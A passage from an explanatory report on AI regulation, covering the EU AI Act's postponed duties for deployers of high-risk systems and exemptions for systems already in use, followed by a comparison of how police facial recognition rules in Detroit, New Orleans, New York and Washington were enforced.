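- tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell people when one helps to make decisions about them
- obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority for retrospective facial recognition in a criminal investigation, at the latest within 48 hours, unless police are making an initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

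Public bodies must also register their use of most high-risk systems and assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment that Orrick describes postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the AI Act allows an employer to rank applicants with AI without a trained overseer, monitoring or notice to the people it rejects, and to delete the logs each week. Data protection law and the act's ban on some predictive policing still apply, and national law may require more.

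Under the act as adopted in 2024, deployers' duties do not apply to a system already in use when they begin unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives a company some reason to buy a system before the duties begin.

The act is stricter than New York's law about who decides which tools it covers. A provider can exempt a tool on the high-risk list if it judges that the tool only does a narrow or preparatory task, but never if the tool profiles people. A CV-ranking tool would therefore be hard to exempt. Whether this works in practice will not be clear before 2028.

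### Why some rules changed conduct

Detroit's rules differ most from the others in who can enforce them. Williams and his lawyers can return to the judge until June 2028, and the city must show the ACLU any proposed change to the policy. In New Orleans, a complaint went to the police department it was about. New York applicants depend on a city agency that mostly could not see the tools, and members of the public cannot enforce M-25-21. Even so, the Department of Labor stopped some uses without a lawsuit. The memo may have helped by making shutdown the default, so an official who had done nothing by the deadline had to switch the tool off or break an explicit instruction.

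Public records let journalists see that searches had fallen in Detroit, but records alone do not control police conduct. The 2019 policy already required weekly reports, and police arrested Woodruff while it was in force. A weekly count of searches does not show what officers did next. New York's police largely meet a weaker requirement to publish their policies, but The Chief reports that their training and oversight still have gaps. The Metropolitan Police's policy, which the High Court upheld in 2026, could likewise be clear and public without showing how officers behave.

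A rule's scope matters as much as its content. Detroit's directive covers every search, and an officer cannot avoid it by calling the match a minor factor in the decision. In New Orleans, New York and Washington, the organisation that would have to obey the rule had a large say in whether it applied.

None of these comparisons has a control group. Detroit's searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021 to 102 in 2023, and three lawsuits, national publicity or the end of a vendor contract might have reduced them without the settlement. The places also differ in ways that could matter more than their rules. For example, police in a city with a determined plaintiff are likely to be under scrutiny already.

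Other Michigan cities may offer a better comparison. The state police let other local forces search the same photographs, and those forces did not sign Detroit's settlement. If searches by similar cities held steady after 2023 while Detroit's collapsed, the case for the rules would be much stronger. The state police quoted $1,000 for Detroit's records, so the figures for ten other cities might cost about $10,000.
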